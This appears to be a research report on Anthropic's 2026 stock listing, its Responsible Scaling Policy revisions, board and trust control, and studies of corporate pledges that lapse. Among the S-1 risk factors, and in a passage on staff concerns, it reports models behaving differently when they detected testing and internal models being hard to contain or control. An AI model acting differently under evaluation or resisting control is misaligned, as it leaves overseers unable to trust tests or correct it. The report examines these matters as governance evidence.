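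The policy in force before February would have required Anthropic to pause if it crossed a threshold for dramatically faster AI research without the matching safeguards ready. Version 3.4 requires it to carry out its own plans. Anthropic will gather records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from staff or AI systems. It will also test its models' behaviour systematically, continue its security research and report on all of this with outside review. These tasks are substantial, but Anthropic can continue training while it completes them.

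It is unclear whether the finding also triggers the conditional promises to delay. The promises apply to highly capable models, but the finding was about Anthropic's general pace of progress, not any particular model. The promises also cover a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but Zinner notes that the company did not identify the future models it had in mind or give a date. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

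### After version 3.4

Version 3.4 appears to have remained in force through the listing. On 12 November, a week before trading began, Zinner found that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August Risk Report. However, the company had already announced another planned change in its Roadmap of 19 October, where it promised a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It reasoned that rules about releasing dangerous models might not be enough if research moved too fast.

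On 30 November, nine months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei was prepared to extend it.

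These measures closely resemble what the 2023 policy would have required of a company whose safeguards were not ready. They support Anthropic's claim that it would still hold back without a binding rule, especially since six weeks is a significant delay when competitors are only months behind. But Anthropic chose when to pause and can choose when to resume, and outsiders have no published standard to cite if it resumes too early.

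Under another, more definite new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Anyone with access to Anthropic's records could check whether it waited 14 days, but the company decides which models qualify and calls the rule experimental. Amodei wrote that Anthropic hoped to formalise such steps "over time". Until it does, the rule depends on a chief executive's essay and is easier to undo than the pause commitment was.

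## Anthropic's stock listing: what the prospectus says and who can change the rules

Anthropic's safety policy now leaves most decisions about dangerous models to the chief executive, a safety officer and the board, so it matters who chooses the directors and what they would lose by holding back a model. Anthropic disclosed much of this in the S-1 it filed on 26 October 2026. The filing's factual claims deserve more weight than similar claims on the company's blog because of the liability attached to an S-1.

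### Promises, goals and warnings

The most binding safety language in the S-1 restates the balancing duty that Anthropic already had as a public benefit corporation. The Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, points out that the company also pledges to keep Claude free of advertising. An outsider could easily recognise a breach, but the pledge has little to do with catastrophic risk.

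Anthropic states its wider mission as a goal, writing in a passage quoted by ABC News, "We strive to help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI. It describes a process for releasing models but sets no limit. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that a team checks each model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and that Anthropic then decides case by case. Anthropic says its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. This wording does not require it to do any of these things, whereas the pause commitment specified when it had to stop.

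The risk factors contain more information. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Gadinis picks out three more specific warnings:

* Its models have behaved differently when they detected that someone was testing them.
* Its monitoring does not cover all the places where customers and staff use its models.
* Claude writes most of the company's code, so Anthropic may lose sight of how its own processes work.

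The first two are admissions of fact, like Airbnb's admission about its unverified listings. They also bear directly on the safety policy, because Anthropic relies on tests and monitoring to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also thinks it mentioned existential risk only briefly because it wanted to sound like a normal business. Anthropic more likely kept the subject short because it was selling shares than out of legal caution, since lawyers usually want more warnings in a prospectus.

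Anthropic handled one warning well. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in an amendment of 2 November, the company told investors it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. By stating this as fact before it sold any shares, it avoided the complaint that Uber's investors had made.

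The same threshold puts Anthropic's pitch to investors in conflict with its safety policy. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The safety policy treats the start of that process as a major danger. Investors are therefore funding progress towards a point where the policy calls for more safeguards and, in some circumstances, a delay.

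### The price of a delay

Sharma suggests that before a launch, directors should ask the finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost. Published figures allow a rough answer for Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the contractual commitments falling due in the year after 30 September 2026 at about $70.7 billion, or nearly $18 billion a quarter. Rijo reports that revenue in the third quarter was just under $17 billion, and that the company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to computing capacity rented at short notice and to a donation-matching scheme.

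Listing has made it easier for Anthropic to afford a short delay to a model. The company would lose only part of a quarter's revenue, because it could still sell its other models. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion, and Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and a concurrent private share sale. Together these would cover more than three years of commitments at the current rate, though the cash must pay for other things too.

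A long delay would be harder to sustain. Anthropic has signed commitments of roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it can meet them only if revenue keeps growing. Some of its financing also depends on growth. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts attached to the S-1 let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out. Google bought $10 billion of shares at the listing, which counted towards its funding, and $10 billion remained available. The remaining $10 billion is small compared with Anthropic's cash, but the contract shows how a backer can penalise slow growth without casting a vote.

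Caution can also earn money. Gadinis argues that Anthropic sells "trust and predictability" to businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, whereas xAI relies more on advertising and gains from a chatbot that keeps people talking. If he is right, Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep promises that customers can observe, such as reliable behaviour. It has less commercial reason to maintain protections that few customers would notice, such as defences against a foreign government stealing a model. A careful release is also weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about its reputation with banks might have been just as careful.

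### The founders' 50.1%

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them on the market.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most of the board | No |
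| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Selling more Class A shares cannot dilute the founders' majority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in that majority. Chief executive Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Anthropic told buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

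The founders have to act as a group. If a majority cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The founders' share disappears if the group has fewer than three of its seven members for 90 days. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Once the founders' share has gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Etsy also had a staggered board in 2017, and it did not stop activist investors from campaigning for change.

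For now, a shareholder campaign like the one at Etsy could not win a vote at Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which will hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the listing, have no general vote either. Founder control is common, since nearly half of the technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Google's founders also used more than one class in 2004, but this did not stop the company's leaders from later dropping the weapons pledge.

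### The trust's four seats

The founders' 50.1% lets them elect only three of the seven directors. Unusually, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, a right it has had since February 2026, and it can generally remove them too. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The four trustees in office are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic says in the S-1 that it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four became known for work in AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body that is not an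 AI safety body, and the current membership supports that description. The trustees could correct this by filling the vacancy with an AI safety expert.

Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must give the board's nominating committee advance notice. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, and it has used the exemption to include Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister. The notice requirement therefore lets an executive learn of an appointment before it happens, but it doesn't require the trustees to seek approval.

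Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

Trustees mostly have to work by giving advice and choosing directors. In the S-1, Anthropic says the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss republication from the Wall Street Journal, however, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. That is true of some Risk Reports, which need its approval.

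### How others could overrule the trust

Before the listing, Anthropic kept secret the terms on which anyone could overrule the trust. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the charter and found no way for shareholders to overrule the trust without its consent. The post concluded that any such power must be in the trust's own unpublished agreement. Anthropic then filed that agreement with the S-1.

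Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Outside investors could not do so alone. This protects the trust from the people most likely to care only about profit, but leaves it exposed to insiders, many of whom have most of their wealth in Anthropic shares. Employees may still resist the founders, since many joined because of the company's safety practices. However, the special employee stock disappears if its holder goes to work for a rival, so an employee who left for a competitor in protest would lose their vote.

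The trustees, the company and the founders' group can enforce the trust agreement in court, but doing so is hard for anyone else. Sharma notes that an outside investor, or a group, must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year and keep that stake until the case ends. At the offering price, such a stake would cost well over $50 billion, and someone who bought on the first trading day could not qualify before November 2027. The threshold for suing over the balancing duty, a separate claim, is far lower.

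### Who can rewrite the safety policy

If Anthropic's managers wanted to end the trust's right to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, the directors would decide after consulting the trust, and shareholders would have no vote.

On a full board of seven, a change to the policy needs four votes, so the three directors elected by the founders' majority would need at least one of the trust's four directors to vote with them. The trust cannot veto the change, but it could replace its directors before the vote or have new ones reverse it afterwards. If the trust's four directors voted together, they could also tighten the policy over the founders' objections and dismiss a chief executive who refused to carry it out.

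The trust's control of the policy is less secure than its four of seven board seats suggest. On 7 October, loops counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders, and one vacancy among the trust's seats. The vacancy left the trust without the majority it was entitled to, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie. One of the trust's four seats also requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own.

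Having the votes may not be enough either. OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Fortune (2026) reports, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, had prompted the dismissal. But directors who tried to stop a profitable release could face a similar revolt from staff with valuable shares.

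Investors worry about the opposite danger, that nobody can restrain a board that puts its mission first. A critic told Fortune that the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's could do whatever it liked, however much it hurt the parent company, Unilever. Buyers of Anthropic's shares could read the terms first, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), published before the company filed, predicted that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less.

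Decisions on individual models rarely need the board's approval. Under the policy, the chief executive and the safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must approve only the Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with other companies' models. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on a risky release. OpenAI's safety committee has more power on paper, because OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release. Anthropic's safety and risk committee helps to oversee safety, but it has no comparable agreement with a public official behind it. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

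### Which pledges the company or its founders can withdraw

| Pledge | Who could end or weaken it |
|---|---|
| The public purpose in the charter | The board and stockholders together, with the founders holding most of the general vote |
| The trust's right to elect most directors | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| The Responsible Scaling Policy | The board, after consulting the trust |
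| No advertising in Claude | The company |
| Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | The company, except where a signed contract includes them |
| A public report every year on the company's benefit to society | The company, down to the legal minimum of one every two years for stockholders |
| At least 5% of the stock for a public benefit fund | Partly carried out, since the company has already moved 846.8 million shares |
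| The founders' promise to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares | Each founder, for any shares not yet given or legally bound |

Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Giving away 80%, as the founders have promised, would leave each with about $4 billion. That would weaken their personal interest in putting profit first but not remove it, and a founder who plans to give shares to charity still has a reason to want a high share price. Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke, so giving shares away need not reduce a founder's influence.

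Anthropic's yearly report goes beyond what Delaware law requires. In the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". The report measures that progress against five aims and ends with comments from the trust. But Anthropic chose the aims and assessed its own progress, as the law allows.

### Costs Anthropic accepted before the listing

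The dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of Anthropic being penalized for keeping a commitment. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Google, by contrast, accepted a contract allowing any lawful use.

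Anthropic could probably have ended the dispute by giving way, and it had a strong reason to do so before selling shares to the public, but it went to court instead. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, so the company sold its shares with the matter unresolved.

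This is good evidence that Anthropic meant its limits on military use, because it kept them after learning what it would lose by doing so. It is weaker evidence about the company's other pledges. Keeping the limits probably helped Anthropic with some customers and recruits, and they concerned how the government might use a model, whereas the pause commitment concerned whether to build one.

Delayed releases are the other cost. In the letter that opens the prospectus, the founders say Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Gadinis cites the restricted release of the Mythos model in spring 2026 as a decision the company explained clearly. The restriction was real and visible to outsiders. The lost revenue is harder to judge, because "substantial" is vague and the limited release also advertised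 the model's power.

### Evidence on the other side

Anthropic's policy is not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but makes the rest of Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development depend on the whole industry. That condition is consistent with the reason the company gave for dropping its pause commitment. Sarah Kreps of Cornell, speaking to ABC News, asked whether competition from Chinese models would lead American developers to "rethink some of those guardrails" as well.

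Anthropic's lobbying is a test of whether it believes that only common rules can work. One of the five aims in its public benefit report is to make AI safety a universal practice "backstopped by law". On 16 October, ten days before the S-1, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws.

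Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A company may also propose a modest bill because it thinks a stronger one cannot pass. Even so, the draft is awkward for Anthropic, which gave up a binding promise on the grounds that everyone should be bound and then drafted a law that would make it very hard for the government to stop anyone.

Five days after trading began, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. In internal tests, the companies had found these models hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic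 replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

These employees know more than any outside critic, although Axios did not establish how many of them hold each view. Their worries are more reason to doubt the company's assurances than its sincerity, since a developer can mean its pledges and still build something it cannot control. If managers knew of these results before the registration took effect on 18 November, investors could also ask whether the risk factors described them fully enough.

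Anthropic disclosed its pause in releases six days after the Axios report. In the S-1 it had said only that it might hold models back, and now it was doing so as a listed company. The shares had briefly fallen below the $83 offer price in their first week. By 4 December, four days after the disclosure, they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Other news also moved the price, but there was clearly no mass sell-off after the first delay.

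## Larger studies of listing, investor pressure and lapsed pledges

A few days' trading in Anthropic's shares is weak evidence about how listing affects safety. Researchers have studied related questions in samples of hundreds of companies. Some measured how companies behave after they list or face investor pressure, and others checked what happened to public pledges.

### Companies that listed and companies that withdrew

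A before-and-after comparison can make listing look harmful when it isn't. For example, if companies tend to go public just after their best research has paid off, their later research will look worse whether or not listing had any effect. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, reduced this problem by comparing companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew it and stayed private, since both groups had wanted to list.

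Weaker companies may still be more likely to withdraw their IPOs, so Bernstein also used movements in the Nasdaq share index after each company filed, while banks were gathering orders from investors. A falling market leads some companies to withdraw regardless of the quality of their research. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), almost a third of IPO withdrawals between 1985 and 2003 happened in 2000, the year the dot-com bubble burst.

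An invented example shows how this helps to isolate a cause. Suppose 100 companies file just before the market rises, and 90 of them list. Another 100 similar companies file just before it falls, and only 60 list. Five years later, research quality averages 97 points in the first group and 100 in the second. If the groups differed only in market conditions after filing, the 30 extra listings caused the three-point gap, so each lowered its company's score by ten points on average (3 divided by 0.3).

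The reasoning fails if the market swing also affected research in some other way. In an early draft, Bernstein (2011) argued that such brief swings were unlikely to change a company's innovation years later. This is plausible for an ordinary dip, but less so for a crash that also cuts off other funding.

Bernstein found that the quality of companies' own research fell after they listed. Their patents received about 40% fewer citations within five years, while the companies that stayed private showed no such change. Skilled inventors left, and those who remained became less productive. The listed companies also hired new people and bought innovations from outside, so part of the change was in where they got their ideas.

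Patents are very different from safety pledges, although both patenting and an AI developer's safety work depend on keeping skilled researchers. A larger problem is that the method cannot detect what companies do before they file. A company that softens a pledge to prepare for an IPO does so before it completes or withdraws the offering, so the change would appear in both groups. Even repeating Bernstein's study exactly with AI companies would therefore miss a revision like Anthropic's in February 2026.

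### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

Once a company lists, analysts at banks and research firms usually forecast its profits, and investors may sell its shares if it falls short. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether managers trying to avoid such a miss put their workers at greater risk.

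*Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017) used injury records that the US workplace safety regulator collected from 2002 to 2011. The sample had 35,350 observations, each covering one workplace for one year, from 868 companies. The study compared companies that met or only just beat their earnings forecast with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably, because a company that barely reaches its target is more likely to have strained to get there.

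OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that barely reached their targets, compared with one in 27 at the others. After allowing for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimate that the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher in the first group. Those companies also gave employees more work and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which managers can reduce at short notice.

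Pressure to meet forecasts explains the pattern better than a busy year does, although the study doesn't prove that pressure is the cause. If busy years raised both profits and injuries, we would not expect companies that comfortably beat their forecasts to have fewer injuries. The study also compares listed companies only with each other, at times of more and less pressure, so it doesn't show whether they were safer before they listed.

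Analysts may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially those with weak internal governance. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Managers may still cut corners when profits are close to a forecast, even if they take more care overall when many outsiders are asking questions.

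### Conflicting results on listed and private employers

Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, compared listed US companies directly with similar private ones and found fewer injuries at the listed companies. Before any adjustment for other differences, the gap in injury rates per hour worked was about 8%, according to figures in the online appendix to *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*

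Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to scrutiny by the press and regulators. Journalists paid more attention to safety problems at listed companies, and regulators gave those companies more unscheduled inspections and heavier fines. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. The closures provide the study's best evidence about causes, since a newspaper rarely closes because of a nearby factory's safety record.

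By contrast, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) found in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* that injury rates fell at listed US companies after private equity firms bought them and took them off the stock market. The fall was 11% to 15%, according to the Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*, and regulators also found fewer violations. The new owners mostly cut jobs at workplaces where the risk of injury was already fairly low, so outsourcing dangerous jobs probably doesn't explain the fall.

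These two studies conflict, since one links a stock market listing with fewer injuries and the other found fewer injuries after companies gave up their listing. Both results would be possible if private equity firms are better managers than most private owners, which they might be. But in a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues reported no fall in injuries at companies that were already private before the buyout, where better management should also have helped. They linked the improvement at the formerly listed companies to relief from pressure for short-term results.

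Neither method is conclusive. Cohn and colleagues measured injuries before and after a change of owner, which removes many differences between workplaces. But the buyers chose which companies to buy and changed much more than whether those companies were listed. Liang and colleagues compared different companies, which may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

Cohn and colleagues also found that companies whose injuries fell more were more likely to go public again later. Owners preparing for an IPO may sometimes have a reason to improve safety, although a safer company may also be easier to sell.

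It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI. Injuries are common enough to count, and inspectors and reporters can discover them. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would be extremely rare, and often only the developer can measure how close a model is to being dangerous. If listed companies are safer because outsiders can see their accidents, that advantage may not extend to hidden risks.

### Climate targets that disappeared

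Corporate climate targets resemble AI safety pledges more closely, because they are voluntary public promises that an outsider can check. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025, *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*) examined 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and had reported their progress to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data. The researchers counted a target as having disappeared if the company had not met it and stopped reporting on it before the final results. They left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

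| Outcome of the 2020 target | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the press covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

More than three targets disappeared for every one that a company said it had missed. For example, the Finnish airline Finnair did not mention its 2020 goal in its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

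Some companies replaced their old targets with more ambitious ones, so dropping a target was not always an evasion. But among the companies with disappeared targets whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from published emissions, 63% would have missed their targets. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic is not the main explanation.

Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, press sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals after companies missed their targets. Press sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when companies announced the targets, but share prices had not moved.

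Only 26 of the companies that missed their targets acknowledged it in their sustainability reports, including all three whose missed targets the press covered. Shares in two of those three, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, fell by about 4% and 6% relative to the market around the time of the articles. Other news may explain those falls, but a company watching would have had little reason to volunteer a failure. AI companies may face a similar incentive to stay quiet, as the contrast between xAI and Zhipu suggests.

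The results rely on companies' own reports to CDP, and the companies with targets already had better environmental records than the others that reported. The results still give a sense of how many lapsed pledges a search of headlines would miss. AI pledges may get more attention, since Anthropic could not drop its pause commitment unnoticed, but most pledges are less well known than that one.

### Whether the board had approved the pledge

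Another way to test a pledge is to ask who agreed to it. In 2019 the chief executives of many of the largest US companies signed a statement by their association, the Business Roundtable, committing to serve workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Luca Enriques, a professor of corporate law at Oxford, told Fortune (2021) that the statement was "too generic" to help any of those groups.

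In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) asked the companies which decision-maker was the most senior to approve the statement. They treated board approval as a sign of how seriously each company took it. Of the 48 companies that replied, 47 said the board had not approved it, according to the Shareholder Forum's *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020). Boards normally approve major changes in a company's direction, so the researchers concluded that the chief executives probably did not expect the statement to change much.

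Only about three in ten of the companies answered, so the true share with board approval could be higher, although a company that had obtained approval would have had every reason to say so. A chief executive might also have skipped the board because they believed the company already treated everyone well, in which case they signed sincerely but made no new commitment.

Board approval is a useful test of a pledge because an executive has to explain the pledge to people who can ask what the company would give up to keep it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy meets this test because it needs board approval. But the board can also approve a pledge's removal, so its approval is better evidence that the company took the pledge seriously at the time than that the company will keep it.

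### AI companies' promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what models can do. The researchers broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

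The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed about a year after the others. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this as 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, but half of them made no models that generate audio or images and passed by default.

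The researchers counted only public evidence, which most of the promises did not require, so a low score may mean that a company disclosed little rather than that it broke its promises. The wording also left much to judgement, and two researchers who scored every question separately disagreed on about a quarter of the answers before discussing them.

Ten of the companies were listed and six were private. Both groups averaged about 53%, so listing did not predict how well a company documented its promises. Among the private companies, OpenAI and Anthropic scored at least 80%, and the other four scored between 37% and 43%. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so they could not determine whether any had softened a promise.

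### Counting revisions to safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. They found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some of the wording in their frameworks without a clear justification. But they caution that a company may change its public text without changing what it does.

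*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) gives the most detailed count of such changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. A change counted if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company had to disclose or what consequences it required. Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section.

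| Company | Changes to existing commitments | Weakened, removed or moved | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 117 | 103 (88%) | 48 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 30 (94%) | 10 |
| xAI | 66 | 43 (65%) | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 39 | 23 (59%) | 19 |
| Meta | 24 | 11 (46%) | 57 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 9 (69%) | 8 |
| Naver | 15 | 11 (73%) | 9 |

The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments in the last column. If those count as strengthening, just under half of all changes are weakenings. Anthropic's row covers only its revisions of October 2024 and February 2026, so the table does not rank the companies fairly. The table also gives large and small changes equal weight.

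Zhu also checked whether companies had told readers about the changes, leaving out xAI because it published no account of its revisions. For 64% of changes, readers could not have learned from the company's own account that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. The company had mentioned at least the general subject in about half of those cases, but it did not mention the remaining 30% of all changes in any way.

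By the stricter measure, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. By the looser one, the figures were almost equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore seem about as willing to mention a subject when they weaken a commitment as when they strengthen one, but less likely to state the weakening clearly. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its danger thresholds. One threshold had previously given a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example, but the new version contained no number.

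One of Zhu's examples shows that Anthropic narrowed its pause commitment more than a year before it dropped the rest of it. In October 2024 the company replaced the sentence promising to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account of the revision. Another passage still required Anthropic to pause training if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security, but that security was not in place.

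The study's method has some weaknesses. Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. Versions of Claude did the first pass and the checks, and Claude's developer has the most changes in the sample. Their classifications matched Zhu's well on what had changed but much less well on whether a company had announced it. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it had become stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the share of weakenings falls from 75% to 70%.

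Zhu's published figures allow a rough comparison of private and listed companies, though Zhu did not make one. Companies that were private when they revised their frameworks weakened 84% of the commitments they changed, compared with 62% for companies that were listed or had a listed parent. xAI's June 2026 revision, which followed SpaceX's IPO, belongs in the listed group.

The gap between private and listed companies could reflect preparation for an IPO, a retreat from unusually ambitious early promises, or both, so it doesn't show that staying private makes companies weaken their pledges. Anthropic accounts for nearly two-thirds of the changes in the private group, and it had more to cut back because it started with one of the most demanding policies. All three private companies were also raising huge sums and moving toward a stock listing.

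### The missing before-and-after study

None of these researchers measured safety pledges at AI companies before and after an IPO. To do that, they would need a fair number of developers that had published pledges well before planning to list, a similar group that stayed private, and dated copies of every revision over several years. Zhu's archive now has many of those copies, but there are too few listings, and those of Zhipu, SpaceX and Anthropic are all less than a year old. OpenAI's postponed IPO might allow a comparison like Bernstein's, since early reports attributed the delay to volatile share prices. But comparing one company that listed with one that waited could not separate the effect of listing from their other differences.

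## What the cases share, and whether the timing shows a cause

Until enough AI companies have listed for a proper study, comparing individual cases is the next best option. The table covers eleven pledges, starting with those that companies softened before listing, followed by those they softened afterwards and those they apparently never carried out. It leaves out Uber and Lyft because investors sued them over how they had described safety, not over a pledge they withdrew.

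| Pledge | Legal strength | Form of softening | Time from listing | Reason given | Notice given | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: benefit corporation status | Charter, under Musk's control | Deletion | 2 years before | None | None | None |
| OpenAI: cap on investors' profits | Two attorneys general had to accept the change | Looser limit, then deletion | Not yet listed | Investors made it a condition of funding | Announced | Ordinary shares, plus safety conditions |
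| OpenAI: promise to stop competing | Company policy | Apparent silent lapse | Not yet listed | None | None | Five general principles |
| Anthropic: pause commitment | Policy needing board approval | Deletion | 9 months before | A lone pause would let careless rivals set the pace | Announced and explained | Risk Reports, public goals, conditional promises |
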